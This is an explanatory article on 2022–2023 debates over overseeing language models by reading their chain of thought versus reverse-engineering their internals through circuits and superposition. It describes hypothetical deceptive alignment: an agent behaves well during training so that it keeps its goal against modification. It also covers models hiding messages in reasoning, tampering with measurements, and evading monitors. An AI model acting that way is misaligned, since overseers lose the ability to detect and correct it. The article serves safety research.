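# Reading a model's written reasoning or reverse-engineering its internals: the 2022–2023 comparison of two routes to AI oversight

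## What does it mean to oversee a model by its written reasoning or by its internals?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one fragment at a time. Given a question, it continues with an answer. Overseeing such a model means checking what it does, and catching and correcting behaviour that its developers do not want. The simplest way to do this is to check only its answers. In 2022 and 2023, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, wanted to know the reasons behind the answers, and they had two ways to look for them. The first was to read the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer, called *chain of thought* or externalized reasoning. The second was *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out the algorithms that its numbers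 carry out, somewhat as an engineer might reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled file.

### One question, answered twice

Software first cuts a language model's input text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The numbers then pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which transforms them in turn. Most language models use a design called the transformer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main components: attention layers, which move information between token positions, and other layers, which process the information at each position with collections of simple units called neurons.

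A network's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and they stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are temporary numbers that it computes from the weights and each input. One run of the input through all the layers is a *forward pass*, which produces one token of output. Software adds that token to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a Google model for mathematics. Its largest version has about 540 billion weights and 118 layers, and each layer passes on 18,432 numbers for every token. That comes to more than two million activations per token, not counting those computed inside the layers.

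A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have? *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a model answering this question in two ways.

In the first, the researchers preceded the question with a similar one and its bare answer. The model followed the pattern and immediately answered 27. It produced that number in one forward pass, or a few if the number spanned several tokens, and did any adding and subtracting in its activations. An overseer reading the output sees only a wrong number. No way of adding and subtracting 23, 20 and 6 gives 27, so the text gives no basis for guessing the mistake. To find it, the overseer would have to examine those activations and the weights that produced them.

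In the second prompt, the sample question came with a worked solution. The model then wrote that using 20 of the 23 apples left 3, and that adding 6 gave the answer, 9. Each token still came from a forward pass through the same layers, but the 3 was now part of the text, and every later pass received it as input. An overseer can check the subtraction by reading it. They can also change the 3 to a 4, let the model continue, and see whether the answer becomes 10.

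In the second case, the weights and activations are still there to examine, and there are more activations than before because the model ran once for every token of the working. The text does not show how the network got from "23 - 20" to 3, because that step took place inside a forward pass, where only interpretability could trace it.

### Features, circuits and superposition

Nobody can make sense of two million numbers one at a time, so interpretability researchers look for larger units. A *feature* is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or a number ending in 6. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three definitions and were not fully happy with any of them. One of these, "anything a human can understand", would exclude concepts that a network has found and people have not. They settled for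 defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a dedicated neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

A *circuit* is a set of features and the connections through which some of them cause others. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the company's model Claude. When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, one path estimates the sum while another determines its last digit, and the two combine to give 95.

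In large language models, it seems rare for a neuron to stand for only one feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons. It does this by giving each feature a direction, meaning a pattern spread over many neurons, and letting the patterns overlap.

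Suppose two features are present with strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂, and their directions are *W*₁ and *W*₂. The activations are then *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂. If the directions are at right angles, a later layer can recover each strength exactly. However, a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. If the directions only need to be *almost* at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with *n*, but the features then interfere, meaning that one active feature makes others look slightly active.

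Elhage and colleagues used networks small enough to understand completely to show that a network can represent more features than it has numbers to store them in. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

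Rarity matters because features arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature at full strength makes each of its neighbours look about a third active. The other two corners are 144 degrees away, where the cosine is negative, and the network's last step turns negative values into zero. A threshold can filter out the weak false signals if neighbours seldom appear together. When features are common, neighbours do appear together, and the network can no longer distinguish between several possible combinations.

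Each of the two numbers in such a network means very little on its own, because it responds to at least four of the five features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, suggests thinking of this kind of network as a compressed version of a larger, imaginary one in which every neuron has a single meaning. Interpreting it then means undoing the compression without having seen the larger network. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalize from the toy result to real networks.

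### Why good answers were not enough

Both kinds of inspection take much more work than grading the model's answers. The case for doing that work rests largely on a worry called *deceptive alignment*, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) illustrates with an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent has learned the goal of reaching corner B as often as possible. It has two training runs, followed by three deployment runs. If it goes to B in either training run, training permanently changes its goal to A. During deployment, nothing changes the agent.

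Suppose the agent knows all this and plans ahead. Going straight to B would get it there only once in five runs, while going to A twice would preserve its goal and let it reach B three times. Behaving perfectly until training ends therefore serves its learned goal better.

During training, this agent and a properly aligned one both go to corner A each time, but for different reasons. An overseer who checks only the destination cannot tell them apart, and a hundred more training runs checked the same way would not help as long as the agent expects training to end.

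The paper lists three conditions for this to happen: the system must have a goal that extends beyond the next training update, have some model of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to go away eventually. These conditions could be possible without being likely, and in 2019 the whole phenomenon was hypothetical. The paper also considers choosing between systems by their internal workings and judges this infeasible, mainly because the tools for looking inside were too weak. Even with better tools, the inspector might need to be better at finding problems than the system is at hiding them.

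A much milder version of the problem occurs in ordinary mathematics. Lewkowycz and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct, regardless of the reasoning. They then read the solutions that a mid-sized Minerva model had written for 100 problems, and estimated that about 8% of the correct answers rested on incomplete or mistaken reasoning. The figure was 30% at the hardest level, though that comes from only 20 problems. Nothing here suggests deceit, but reading the steps caught errors that checking the final answers had missed.

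### The two starting points in 2022

The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a reading list kept by the writer Gwern, has examples from 2020 of users getting OpenAI's GPT-3 to write out its steps. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes the "scratchpads" that came next, in which models wrote down intermediate computations, chiefly for programs. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues introduced a simpler method, which placed eight worked examples before each question and changed no weights. It raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The benefit appeared at around 100 billion weights; smaller models mostly gained nothing, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to make a model write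 out its steps without any examples.

Wei and colleagues also ran two control experiments that bear on oversight. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning and did about as well as with no reasoning. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer, and again there was little gain. So the steps helped because of their content and because they came before the answer. This is decent evidence that the model relied partly on the text to solve those problems, though it does not show that the text contained all of the model's reasoning. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour and said that a full account of the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

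The most striking score of that year came in June, when Minerva reached 50.3% on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems. The best published result before that was 6.9%. When Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released the benchmark in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), they reported low accuracy even for enormous models and thought it impractical to reach strong mathematical reasoning by scaling alone.

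Step-by-step writing was only part of the reason for Minerva's score. PaLM 540B, the general model from which Google built Minerva, scored 8.8%. Further training on mathematical text raised that to 33.6% with one attempt at each problem, and sampling 64 attempts and taking the most common answer raised it to 50.3%. Still, every attempt was a worked solution in ordinary language and notation. In August, Tamera Lanham, an engineer who had moved into AI safety research, cited the 50.3% in a post that proposed *externalized reasoning oversight*, which means making a model think in text and approving or rejecting its behaviour based on that text.

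The clearest demonstrations of interpretability, however, came from image classifiers and from toy networks like the one with the pentagon. As late as October 2023, a leading result in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, was the extraction of features from a one-layer transformer. Minerva, by comparison, had 118 layers. The models that wrote the most useful reasoning were very large, so their internals were the hardest to interpret.

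### Faithfulness and monitorability

Whether a chain of thought can substitute for inspecting a model's internals depends on its *faithfulness*, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, which Lanham posted in July 2023, uses the word in this sense. Claude gave an unfaithful explanation when asked how it added 36 and 59 to get 95. It described the method taught in schools, carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, but Anthropic's researchers had found a different process in its internals. Claude gave this explanation after answering, but reasoning written before an answer can also misdescribe the process.

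An overseer may not need the chain of thought to be fully faithful. *Monitorability* is the degree to which an overseer can predict or detect the behaviour of interest from the chain of thought, even if the text leaves things out or gets them wrong. Suppose the agent on the grid plans in writing. It notes that it should go to A until training is over, then gives a muddled account of how it chose its route between the squares. The text is unfaithful about the route, but an overseer looking for deception can still detect it from the stated plan. An agent might also record every step of its planning accurately but in a private shorthand, so that the overseer would learn nothing from it.

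## Who favoured reading the reasoning in 2022–2023, and what did they say about interpretability?

Most of the researchers who proposed overseeing models by reading their written reasoning spoke well of interpretability, and some wanted more of it. One author clearly ranked interpretability below its alternatives in August 2023, but reading the chain of thought was only one of the many alternatives he listed.

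### MIRI's annotated adventures

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research organisation in Berkeley, announced its Visible Thoughts Project in November 2021, two months before Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting. MIRI (2021) offered $200,000 for the first pieces of a dataset and another $1 million to anyone who could produce it at scale.

The dataset would consist of text adventures, in which a player types an action and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Language models could already play the dungeon master with modest success, but MIRI wanted human authors to do it and to write down their thoughts before each reply. In its sample, the player is a student at a magical academy who hears a shout on the way to breakfast. A roommate says it sounded like Morven, a first-year fire mage. The player sees only this remark, but the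 author has written in the notes that Morven has just found a zombie and is about to attack it with fire, and that the roommate knows nothing about the zombie and will worry that Morven is about to set something alight.

A model retrained on these records would write thoughts first and then use them to write the story. MIRI wanted an untrained observer to be able to predict the story's direction from the thoughts, and it wanted changing a thought to change the story in a controllable way. It guessed that this would take about 100 adventures of 1,000 steps each, which would total some 30 million words and require 20 years of authors' time.

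Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, explained that many alignment proposals, such as inspecting an AI's thinking for early signs of deception, assume that AIs will have thoughts people can interpret. Soares had little hope for these proposals, but he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted evidence on whether the models of the day could be made to think through readable intermediate steps.

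Soares also compared the project with Circuits, Chris Olah's programme for reverse-engineering neural networks. He described his own project as less ambitious because it left open how the model would produce its thoughts internally. He said MIRI did not think the project was better or more fruitful than Circuits-style research, which "deserves all possible dollars that can be productively spent on it". MIRI saw the project as a different approach on which someone might also make progress.

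MIRI stopped recruiting writers in October 2023 and closed the project the following May. Soares continued to have doubts about readable thoughts. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his later book with Yudkowsky, has a page called *But some AIs partly think in English — doesn’t that help?* It describes an AI that looks for the most efficient solution to its situation and takes it. The solution happens to involve lying to its operators, but the AI never thinks the word "lie".

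### Ought and the separate contexts

Ought (2022), a research organisation, argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* for building machine learning systems out of steps that people can understand, and supervising those steps. Developers usually train a system end to end and judge it by its results. Ought gave the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding them, rather than because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

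Its main example was reviewing scientific literature. Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them can make the question precise, search for papers, and check whether each paper studied similar people, was a randomized trial and had an acceptable risk of bias. They can then draw a conclusion from the papers that pass. People can demonstrate and grade each of these short tasks even if nobody ever learns whether the final answer was right.

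This mattered to Ought for two reasons. First, some of the most important tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over decades, provide almost no outcomes to train on. Second, where outcomes can be measured, a capable enough system may find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the job, for example by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions. Such tampering gains the system nothing if its overseers do not rely on outcome measures.

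When Lanham published her own proposal four months later, a member of Ought replied that she and Ought were making similar bets, but that Ought broke the reasoning into steps that did not share the larger context. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model writes one growing text, and each step can draw on everything before it.

Suppose a model is already likely to conclude that iron supplements work. In a single chain of thought, this tendency could influence its verdict on whether a trial was biased without the text mentioning it. A separate run of the model that receives only the trial and the question about bias isn't told what the verdict is for. Information can pass between steps only as text, all of which an overseer can read. Ought therefore expected the separation to ensure that the written reasoning is complete and causally responsible for the conclusion, neither of which a free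 chain of thought guarantees. It also expected the method to handle more complex tasks than one ever-growing text could.

Ought avoided training the whole system on its final results, an option that Lanham left open. Ought had also begun building tools that recorded each step's input and output. If the system wrongly reported that a study had used a placebo, a developer could look for the step that introduced the mistake.

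Each step was still a run of a neural network, and Ought acknowledged that such networks always depend to some extent on outcome-based training. Its method divided tasks into smaller steps but did not show how the network carried out each one. Ought called this work complementary to Olah's interpretability research and to proposals for getting models to reveal what they know, but added that "the better we are at decomposition, the less weight rests on these alternatives".

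Ought was not sure that it would. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had started with structured systems, and end-to-end training had beaten them badly. Ought thought it was still "up in the air" which tasks would favour structured systems and which would favour end-to-end training.

### Lanham's three conditions

Lanham published her proposal on 3 August 2022 as her project in SERI MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers. She wanted to catch models whose reasoning leads them to deceive people or seek power as a means to some other goal. She argued that reading a model's reasoning could achieve this if researchers could test whether the reasoning was authentic, create models whose reasoning was authentic, and oversee that reasoning.

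Lanham admitted that "authentic" was still vaguely defined. It had to cover whatever an overseer would need to trust that no disapproved reasoning could go undetected. Roughly, the text should be complete, contain no hidden messages and be what actually caused the answer. Researchers can edit the text, which helps test whether it caused the answer. She had drafted some tests, but thought that even all of them together were "far from foolproof". She put them in a separate document behind a simple puzzle to keep automated web scrapers from adding them to future models' training data.

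To create authentic reasoners, Lanham suggested giving a model fewer layers, so that it could do less in a single forward pass and would have to rely more on its text. She also suggested training a second network to predict the model's final answer from its activations while the model was still reasoning. In the question about the cafeteria's apples, for example, if the second network can recover the answer, 9, before the model has written a word, the written steps may not be contributing to it. Developers could then train the model to prevent such early predictions, so that it would work out the answer only as it wrote. Lanham called this far from a complete solution. She also wanted such models to be reasonably competitive with ordinary ones, since they could not otherwise serve as a safe alternative.

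Overseers could then filter the reasoning or use it to fine-tune the model. For filtering, automated tools would scan the text for signs of deception or power-seeking before the model's output led to any action. If they found such signs, they would block the action and raise an alarm. These tools could be simpler than the model they monitored. For fine-tuning, people would rate the reasoning itself, and overseers would train the model towards reasoning those people approved of. Lanham was more wary of fine-tuning because it might amount to "optimizing against our interpretability technique", which could teach the model to disguise its reasoning or hide messages in it.

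That phrase suggests that she counted reading the text as a kind of interpretability. Soares did too, and had distinguished "this sort of interpretability" from the sort that Olah did. Her second network also reads the model's activations, so her proposal depends partly on looking inside the model.

One reader of the post thought that reading the reasoning might depend much more heavily on interpretability. The reader wrote that being sure a model's text reflects its internal thinking seems to require solving the whole problem of interpretability. If so, reading the text would not be a shortcut, because an overseer would have to understand the network's internals to know whether it was safe to ignore them. Someone else pointed out that people often deceive themselves when they reason in words, making up respectable grounds for decisions they have already made, and asked what would stop a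 language model from doing the same.

Lanham hoped that her tests, or better ones, would detect written reasoning that had not caused the model's conclusion. Where tests failed, the way developers built or prompted the model might still provide some assurance. She gave the example of a DeepMind method that splits the reasoning between several contexts, much as Ought did. This answers the objection in part. Deleting or changing a step shows whether that step matters, without requiring any understanding of the model's internals. It is less useful for finding out whether the text omits something important, which is what an overseer looking for deception most needs to know. A year later, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* reported experiments in which models sometimes ignored their written reasoning, depending on the task and the size of the model.

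Another critic argued that people have driven species extinct mostly by changing their environments for other purposes, not by setting out to kill them. He said an AI might do the same to people without ever having a thought that an overseer would flag. Lanham replied that she was trying to prevent one particularly dangerous failure, and that many others would remain even if her research succeeded completely.

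The closest anyone came to an outright ranking in 2022 was in a comment on the post. The commenter called the general approach more promising than others "by a significant margin", but didn't say whether the others included interpretability. Lanham claimed only that overseeing a model's reasoning should give stronger guarantees than overseeing its outputs alone, and that people could start work on it immediately.

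### Lanham's view of interpretability

She said more in an interview with Akash Wasil, after she had joined Anthropic as a research resident. When Wasil asked which alignment research excited her, she said she cared most about work that might still help with systems much smarter than people, and she judged several lines of research by that standard.

She said interpretability was "a very good thing to be working on", and "that would be great" if researchers could look inside a network and monitor its thoughts for goals that people had not approved. She was less excited about reinforcement learning from human feedback than about the other methods. In this method, developers look only at a model's outputs and reward the answers that people prefer. She said it made models behave slightly better, but did not reveal what algorithm they had learned or whether they had a goal of their own, and did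 not rule out deceptive alignment.

She favoured externalized reasoning largely because developers were already asking models to think step by step to make their answers more accurate, especially in mathematics. Safety researchers could use the practice without persuading anyone to adopt it. She found it exciting that this was happening "naturally in mainstream capabilities".

The same fact made the approach fragile. Since writing the post, Lanham had become "definitely more worried" that ordinary progress would make it useless, because someone might find another way to let a model spend more computation on a hard problem without producing readable text. She allowed that the probability that chain-of-thought reasoning would last might be low, but thought it more likely than any other specific future she could name. She therefore wanted "a couple people" to bet on it, so that the research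 would already exist if it did last.

Lanham argued for having a few researchers work on a neglected possibility. Her argument would hold even if interpretability were more promising overall, and she did not say which approach she thought was better. A later textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, likewise presented her proposal as a potential complement to interpretability.

### Roger's 20 percent

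Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, argued in late 2022 that language models which had learned only to predict human text would do their difficult thinking visibly, in the text they produced. In his comparison, a person's intuition produces a thought, the thought becomes available to the whole brain, and the next thought builds on it. A language model does something similar with each token it adds to its text. Both can answer easy questions in one step, but have to repeat the cycle many times for something as complicated as deceiving an overseer. Roger said that an adult can easily mislead a five-year-old, but would find it extremely hard if the child could watch every thought the adult had from the beginning.

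Roger wanted to use the first human-level models of this kind for alignment research while people monitored their reasoning. If a model occasionally thought about murder, its overseers could restart it from an earlier point. If it often did, they could shut it down and would have powerful evidence to show governments. He hoped the research would eventually solve alignment for models whose thoughts are not easy to read. He expected developers to lose this readability if they used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would give models an incentive to hide information in their text.

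In 2023, he turned the argument into three claims, which he called the translucent thoughts hypotheses:

- The first AGIs, by which he meant systems able to automate all cognitive tasks, will have language models at their core.
- An effective plan to defeat humanity needs more serial steps than one forward pass of such a model can provide.
- The models will solve complex tasks by writing out intermediate results in English or another human language.

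Roger gave all this a probability of about 20% if AGI arrives before 2030. He thought it was worth preparing for because he expected the main alternative to be opaque systems built by reinforcement learning, which would be much harder to supervise. He also warned that systems with translucent thoughts would not be safe by default.

His standard for the text was lower than Lanham's. He thought it would be hard to make a model write down every important step, and perhaps impossible to define a step. He thought it would be just as hard to stop models from giving reasons that had played no part in their answers, since human writing is full of such reasons. But in his view, if a model cannot plan a takeover without writing some of the plan down, it does not matter whether it skips steps in arithmetic or gives false reasons for preferring one poem to another. Overseers would have to tolerate some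 false alarms, but they could not tolerate crucial information hidden in innocent-looking text.

Roger sketched a safe system of this kind, in which many language models pass each other messages in plain English. An automated overseer summarises the traffic and draws people's attention to anything new or critical. For the most important tasks, several independent teams read each message before it reaches the next model.

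The overseer can miss very little, as a calculation in one of Roger's footnotes shows. Suppose the system produces one deceptive plan an hour and the overseer misses one in a million. Over ten years, the system will produce about 88,000 such plans, with about an 8% chance that at least one gets through. If developers instead use every plan they catch to correct the system, and each correction makes the wait for the next plan 1% longer, the increases compound. Fewer than 700 plans then appear in the ten years, and Roger put the chance of missing one at 0.06%. This improvement depends on training against what the overseer finds, a use of oversight that worried Lanham.

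Roger does not compare this approach with mechanistic interpretability in either post. His 20% is the probability of a future in which reading text could work, so we can't infer from it how he would have divided researchers or money between the two.

### The case for looking inside

Few of interpretability researchers' reasons for studying models' internals involved chains of thought. In 2022, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published a list of 20 ways the field might reduce the risks from AI. One was to predict what future systems would be like. Researchers had found *induction heads*, components that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, and had observed that they appear abruptly during training. Nanda hoped that discoveries like this would lead to something like scientific laws, from which people could extrapolate to larger models.

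Another was to audit a model for deception, which Nanda thought was a much lower bar than understanding the model completely. It might be enough to identify the features and circuits in random parts of the model. He described this as a plan for "worlds where interpretability is harder than I hope".

More ambitiously, some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and look for any related to dangerous abilities or intentions, a strategy Nanda called *enumerative safety*. Olah's plans were broadly similar, but required researchers to solve the problem of superposition first. Others imagined finding a system's goal inside the network and replacing it with a better one. None of these methods relies on what the model writes, so a model could not evade them by leaving its reasoning unwritten.

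Anthropic, where Olah and Lanham both worked, backed several approaches at once in its *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023.

### Segerie's ranking

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie gave the clearest ranking in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023). He set out to criticise Nanda's list but ended up criticising the whole field's account of its usefulness. He wrote that whatever someone wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do it better without it. He thought this was especially true of countering deception, the goal interpretability researchers cited most often.

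Segerie doubted that looking at random parts of a model would help. Researchers had found the circuit that makes GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, prefer the name "Mary" to "John" as the next word in certain sentences. He reckoned that explaining this circuit properly would take a three-hour video, although the circuit accounts for only a single token, and it is not clear how knowing it would help anyone find deception. He also cited a scale by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that divides progress in interpretability into eight levels, of which only the top two offer some way to combat deception. Segerie thought the field had reached level two and had already had negative results at level four.

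He argued that a full list of features would not show whether a model is dangerous, because a feature is not dangerous in itself. A model with a feature that responds to guns may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. Dangerous properties, such as an ability to hack or an awareness of its own situation, combine many ordinary features, and removing those features would make the model less useful.

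The alternatives he suggested included attacking models with adversarial inputs, building small models that deceive on purpose so that people could study them, and prompting. He thought that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, it would most likely have found it by prompting the model. His "miscellaneous baseline strategies" for systems near human level included monitoring the plan and chain of thought of AutoGPT, a program that has a language model plan and carry out tasks in a loop. He also considered replacing one large model with several smaller ones that exchange messages in plain English, so that deceptive thoughts would show up in the messages. A reader objected that the messages might contain hidden information.

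Segerie ranked chain-of-thought monitoring above interpretability, at least for finding deception in the near term, but he gave it about a line and did not argue for it separately. Some of his objections to interpretability would also count against chain-of-thought monitoring. He quoted Hubinger's point that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception. A factory-cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and similarly a model may never think about seizing power until it gets the chance. Before then, an overseer would find no such thoughts in its activations or its text. Segerie also repeated the worry that training a model against a method for reading its thoughts selects for thoughts that the method cannot read. Lanham gave the same warning about fine-tuning.

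Segerie said he had erred on the side of making his claims too strong in order to start a discussion, and he still called interpretability research commendable. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that Segerie was judging a young science by the uses people could already imagine, when big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to foresee. In the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie defended his alternatives as already a good list of neglected research agendas. A critic replied that he had listed them without arguing for them. That complaint seems fair for chain of thought, since a reader could accept everything he wrote about circuits and still not know how often a model's written reasoning could be trusted.

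On 23 September 2023, Segerie publicly defended his position against Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo, an AI safety organisation. According to the transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, the moderator had brought them together because Bushnaq disagreed with the post. Asked for his strongest argument, Segerie said that auditing a model for deception was out of reach. He began with Nanda's idea of examining random parts of the model, which he said needed a more charitable reading before anyone could assess it. The two then turned to reverse engineering and to which concepts researchers should use to describe a network's internals. The debate was about whether interpretability could succeed, and Segerie had not come to defend reading a model's text.

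A later reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, granted that Segerie had three valid general reasons for doubt. But it argued that a blanket critique has to show that interpretability fails to make AI noticeably safer in the vast majority of plausible futures, while a defender only has to describe some reasonably likely futures in which it helps. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) wrote that interpretability researchers were still used to reactions ranging "from skepticism to dismissal", even though the number of successes in the field was growing fast.

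## Why did reading text look cheaper and quicker than reverse-engineering weights?

Lanham said that people could start work on her proposal immediately, but neither she nor Roger estimated the resources it would need. Any comparison with interpretability therefore has to be reconstructed from what researchers on both sides were doing at the time. Four requirements matter: the skill a researcher needs, the labour of explaining one behaviour, the computation behind each answer an overseer checks, and the research still missing before anyone could rely on the method in deployment. Reading text took far less skill and labour. Its advantage in computation was less certain, and neither approach was close to ready for deployment.

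### Getting started

In 2022, a researcher could get a model to write out a chain of thought using only a prompt that contained a few worked examples or an instruction to think step by step. This didn't require access to the model's weights, which the developers of the largest models usually kept private.

The reasoning was written in ordinary language, so the person using the model could be the first to monitor it. When there was too much text for one person, researchers could prompt a second language model to read it. To test whether the text mattered, they could start by making simple edits to it.

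Reading a model's reasoning takes some expertise. Someone who can't solve competition problems will struggle to judge Minerva's solution to one. But many people can solve them, and they could help without first learning how a transformer works.

Interpretability researchers needed the weights, software that could alter activations during a forward pass, and a good grasp of linear algebra. They also needed patience with details unrelated to their research questions. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a Google DeepMind model answers multiple-choice questions. They ended each prompt with an opening bracket so the model would continue with a bare letter. Otherwise it spread its prediction over several almost identical tokens for the same letter, which would have made the measurements less clear. They called such considerations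 "unfortunately common" in this kind of work.

### Twenty-six attention heads for one name

The circuit that Segerie thought would need a three-hour video comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). GPT-2 small, a model with about 117 million weights, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple rule gives the right answer: list the names so far, discard any that appear twice, and output the one left. Wang and four colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to know how the model finds the answer.

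The researchers focused on *attention heads*, which move information from some token positions to others. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. To test a head, they ran the model on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, saved the head's output, and inserted it into a run on the original sentence. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped, the head had been passing on useful information. They called this technique *path patching* because it changes only the route from one head to chosen later parts of the network.

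The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads in the later layers mostly read from Mary's position and copied her name to the output. Four earlier heads steered these three away from John. Those four depended on still earlier heads, which were active at the second "John" and signalled that the name had already appeared. At each stage, the researchers had to guess what the newly found heads did and devise experiments to check. The finished circuit had 26 heads of seven kinds.

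To test how complete this explanation was, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. The full model's average preference for the right name corresponded to odds of about 35 to 1, and the circuit kept 87% of that preference, measured on the logarithmic scale the model uses.

However, when the researchers disabled all three heads that copied Mary's name, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. This led them to a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike after random removals, but a search for the worst cases found removals after which they differed by almost as much as the model's whole original preference.

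A smaller circuit without the spares did as well as the full one on the easier test, although it was less complete. A high score for reproducing the model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found everything involved. Wang and colleagues also did not explain the *MLPs*, the layers of neurons between the attention layers. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task.

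The circuit did help the researchers predict a mistake. The model identifies John because his name is repeated, so repeating Mary's name should make it err. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John handed over the milk, the share of cases in which the model gave John a higher probability than Mary rose from 0.7% to 23%. Repeating John's name instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

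### The same tools in a model 600 times larger

Lieberum and colleagues wanted to know whether such methods would work at a more realistic size. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers of 64 attention heads each, which had to answer exam questions by choosing A, B, C or D. Researchers could not study this ability in a small model. A version of Chinchilla with 7 billion weights scored 26% when it had to give the letter, barely better than guessing, while the large version scored 68%.

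Finding the components that mattered took surprisingly little compute. A transformer adds up the outputs of all its heads and MLPs, and a final matrix *W* converts the total into a score for every possible next token. If a component's output is *f* and the total is divided by a scaling factor *r*, that component directly contributes *Wf*/*r* to the scores. Researchers can therefore measure every component's direct contribution from one forward pass, without a separate experiment for each.

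Lieberum and colleagues averaged these contributions over 128 questions. Of more than 5,000 heads and MLPs, 45 supplied 80% of the total positive contribution to the right letter. When the researchers copied the outputs of those 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's correct letter.

Working out what the components represented was much harder. Some heads read from the label of the correct answer and copied it to the output. The researchers suspected that these heads used a general representation of an item's place in a list, and tested this by replacing A, B, C and D with random capital letters. Their simplified account of the heads then recovered only a third to a half of the effect it should have had. They described the heads' behaviour in a few lines of readable code, but warned that the names in it were correct only "to a first approximation".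 They thought the differences would probably matter for strange inputs (such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D), which would be especially important to an overseer looking for deception.

The tools had scaled, but the study also covered only the last, narrow part of the task. Lieberum and colleagues investigated how Chinchilla turns its chosen answer into a letter. One of the questions asks when Marx thought religion would disappear, and they left how the model knows anything about Marx to future work. They had also picked six subjects that the model was particularly good at.

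### Having a machine do the labelling

If reverse-engineering a handful of attention heads takes months of skilled work, perhaps a language model could do it instead. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 passages of text and a record of how strongly a neuron in GPT-2 responded to each token. GPT-4 then wrote a short explanation, such as that the neuron fires at references to films, characters and entertainment.

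To score an explanation, the researchers had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on other text, then compared the predictions with the real activations. They published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Explaining a model that was already four years old therefore took more than 600,000 uses of GPT-4, since each neuron required one to write the explanation and at least one more to score it.

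OpenAI acknowledged that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4 did worse than people. Asking GPT-4 to look for counterexamples and revise its explanations helped somewhat. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the method also worked less well on larger models, which is a problem for anyone hoping to oversee the largest ones.

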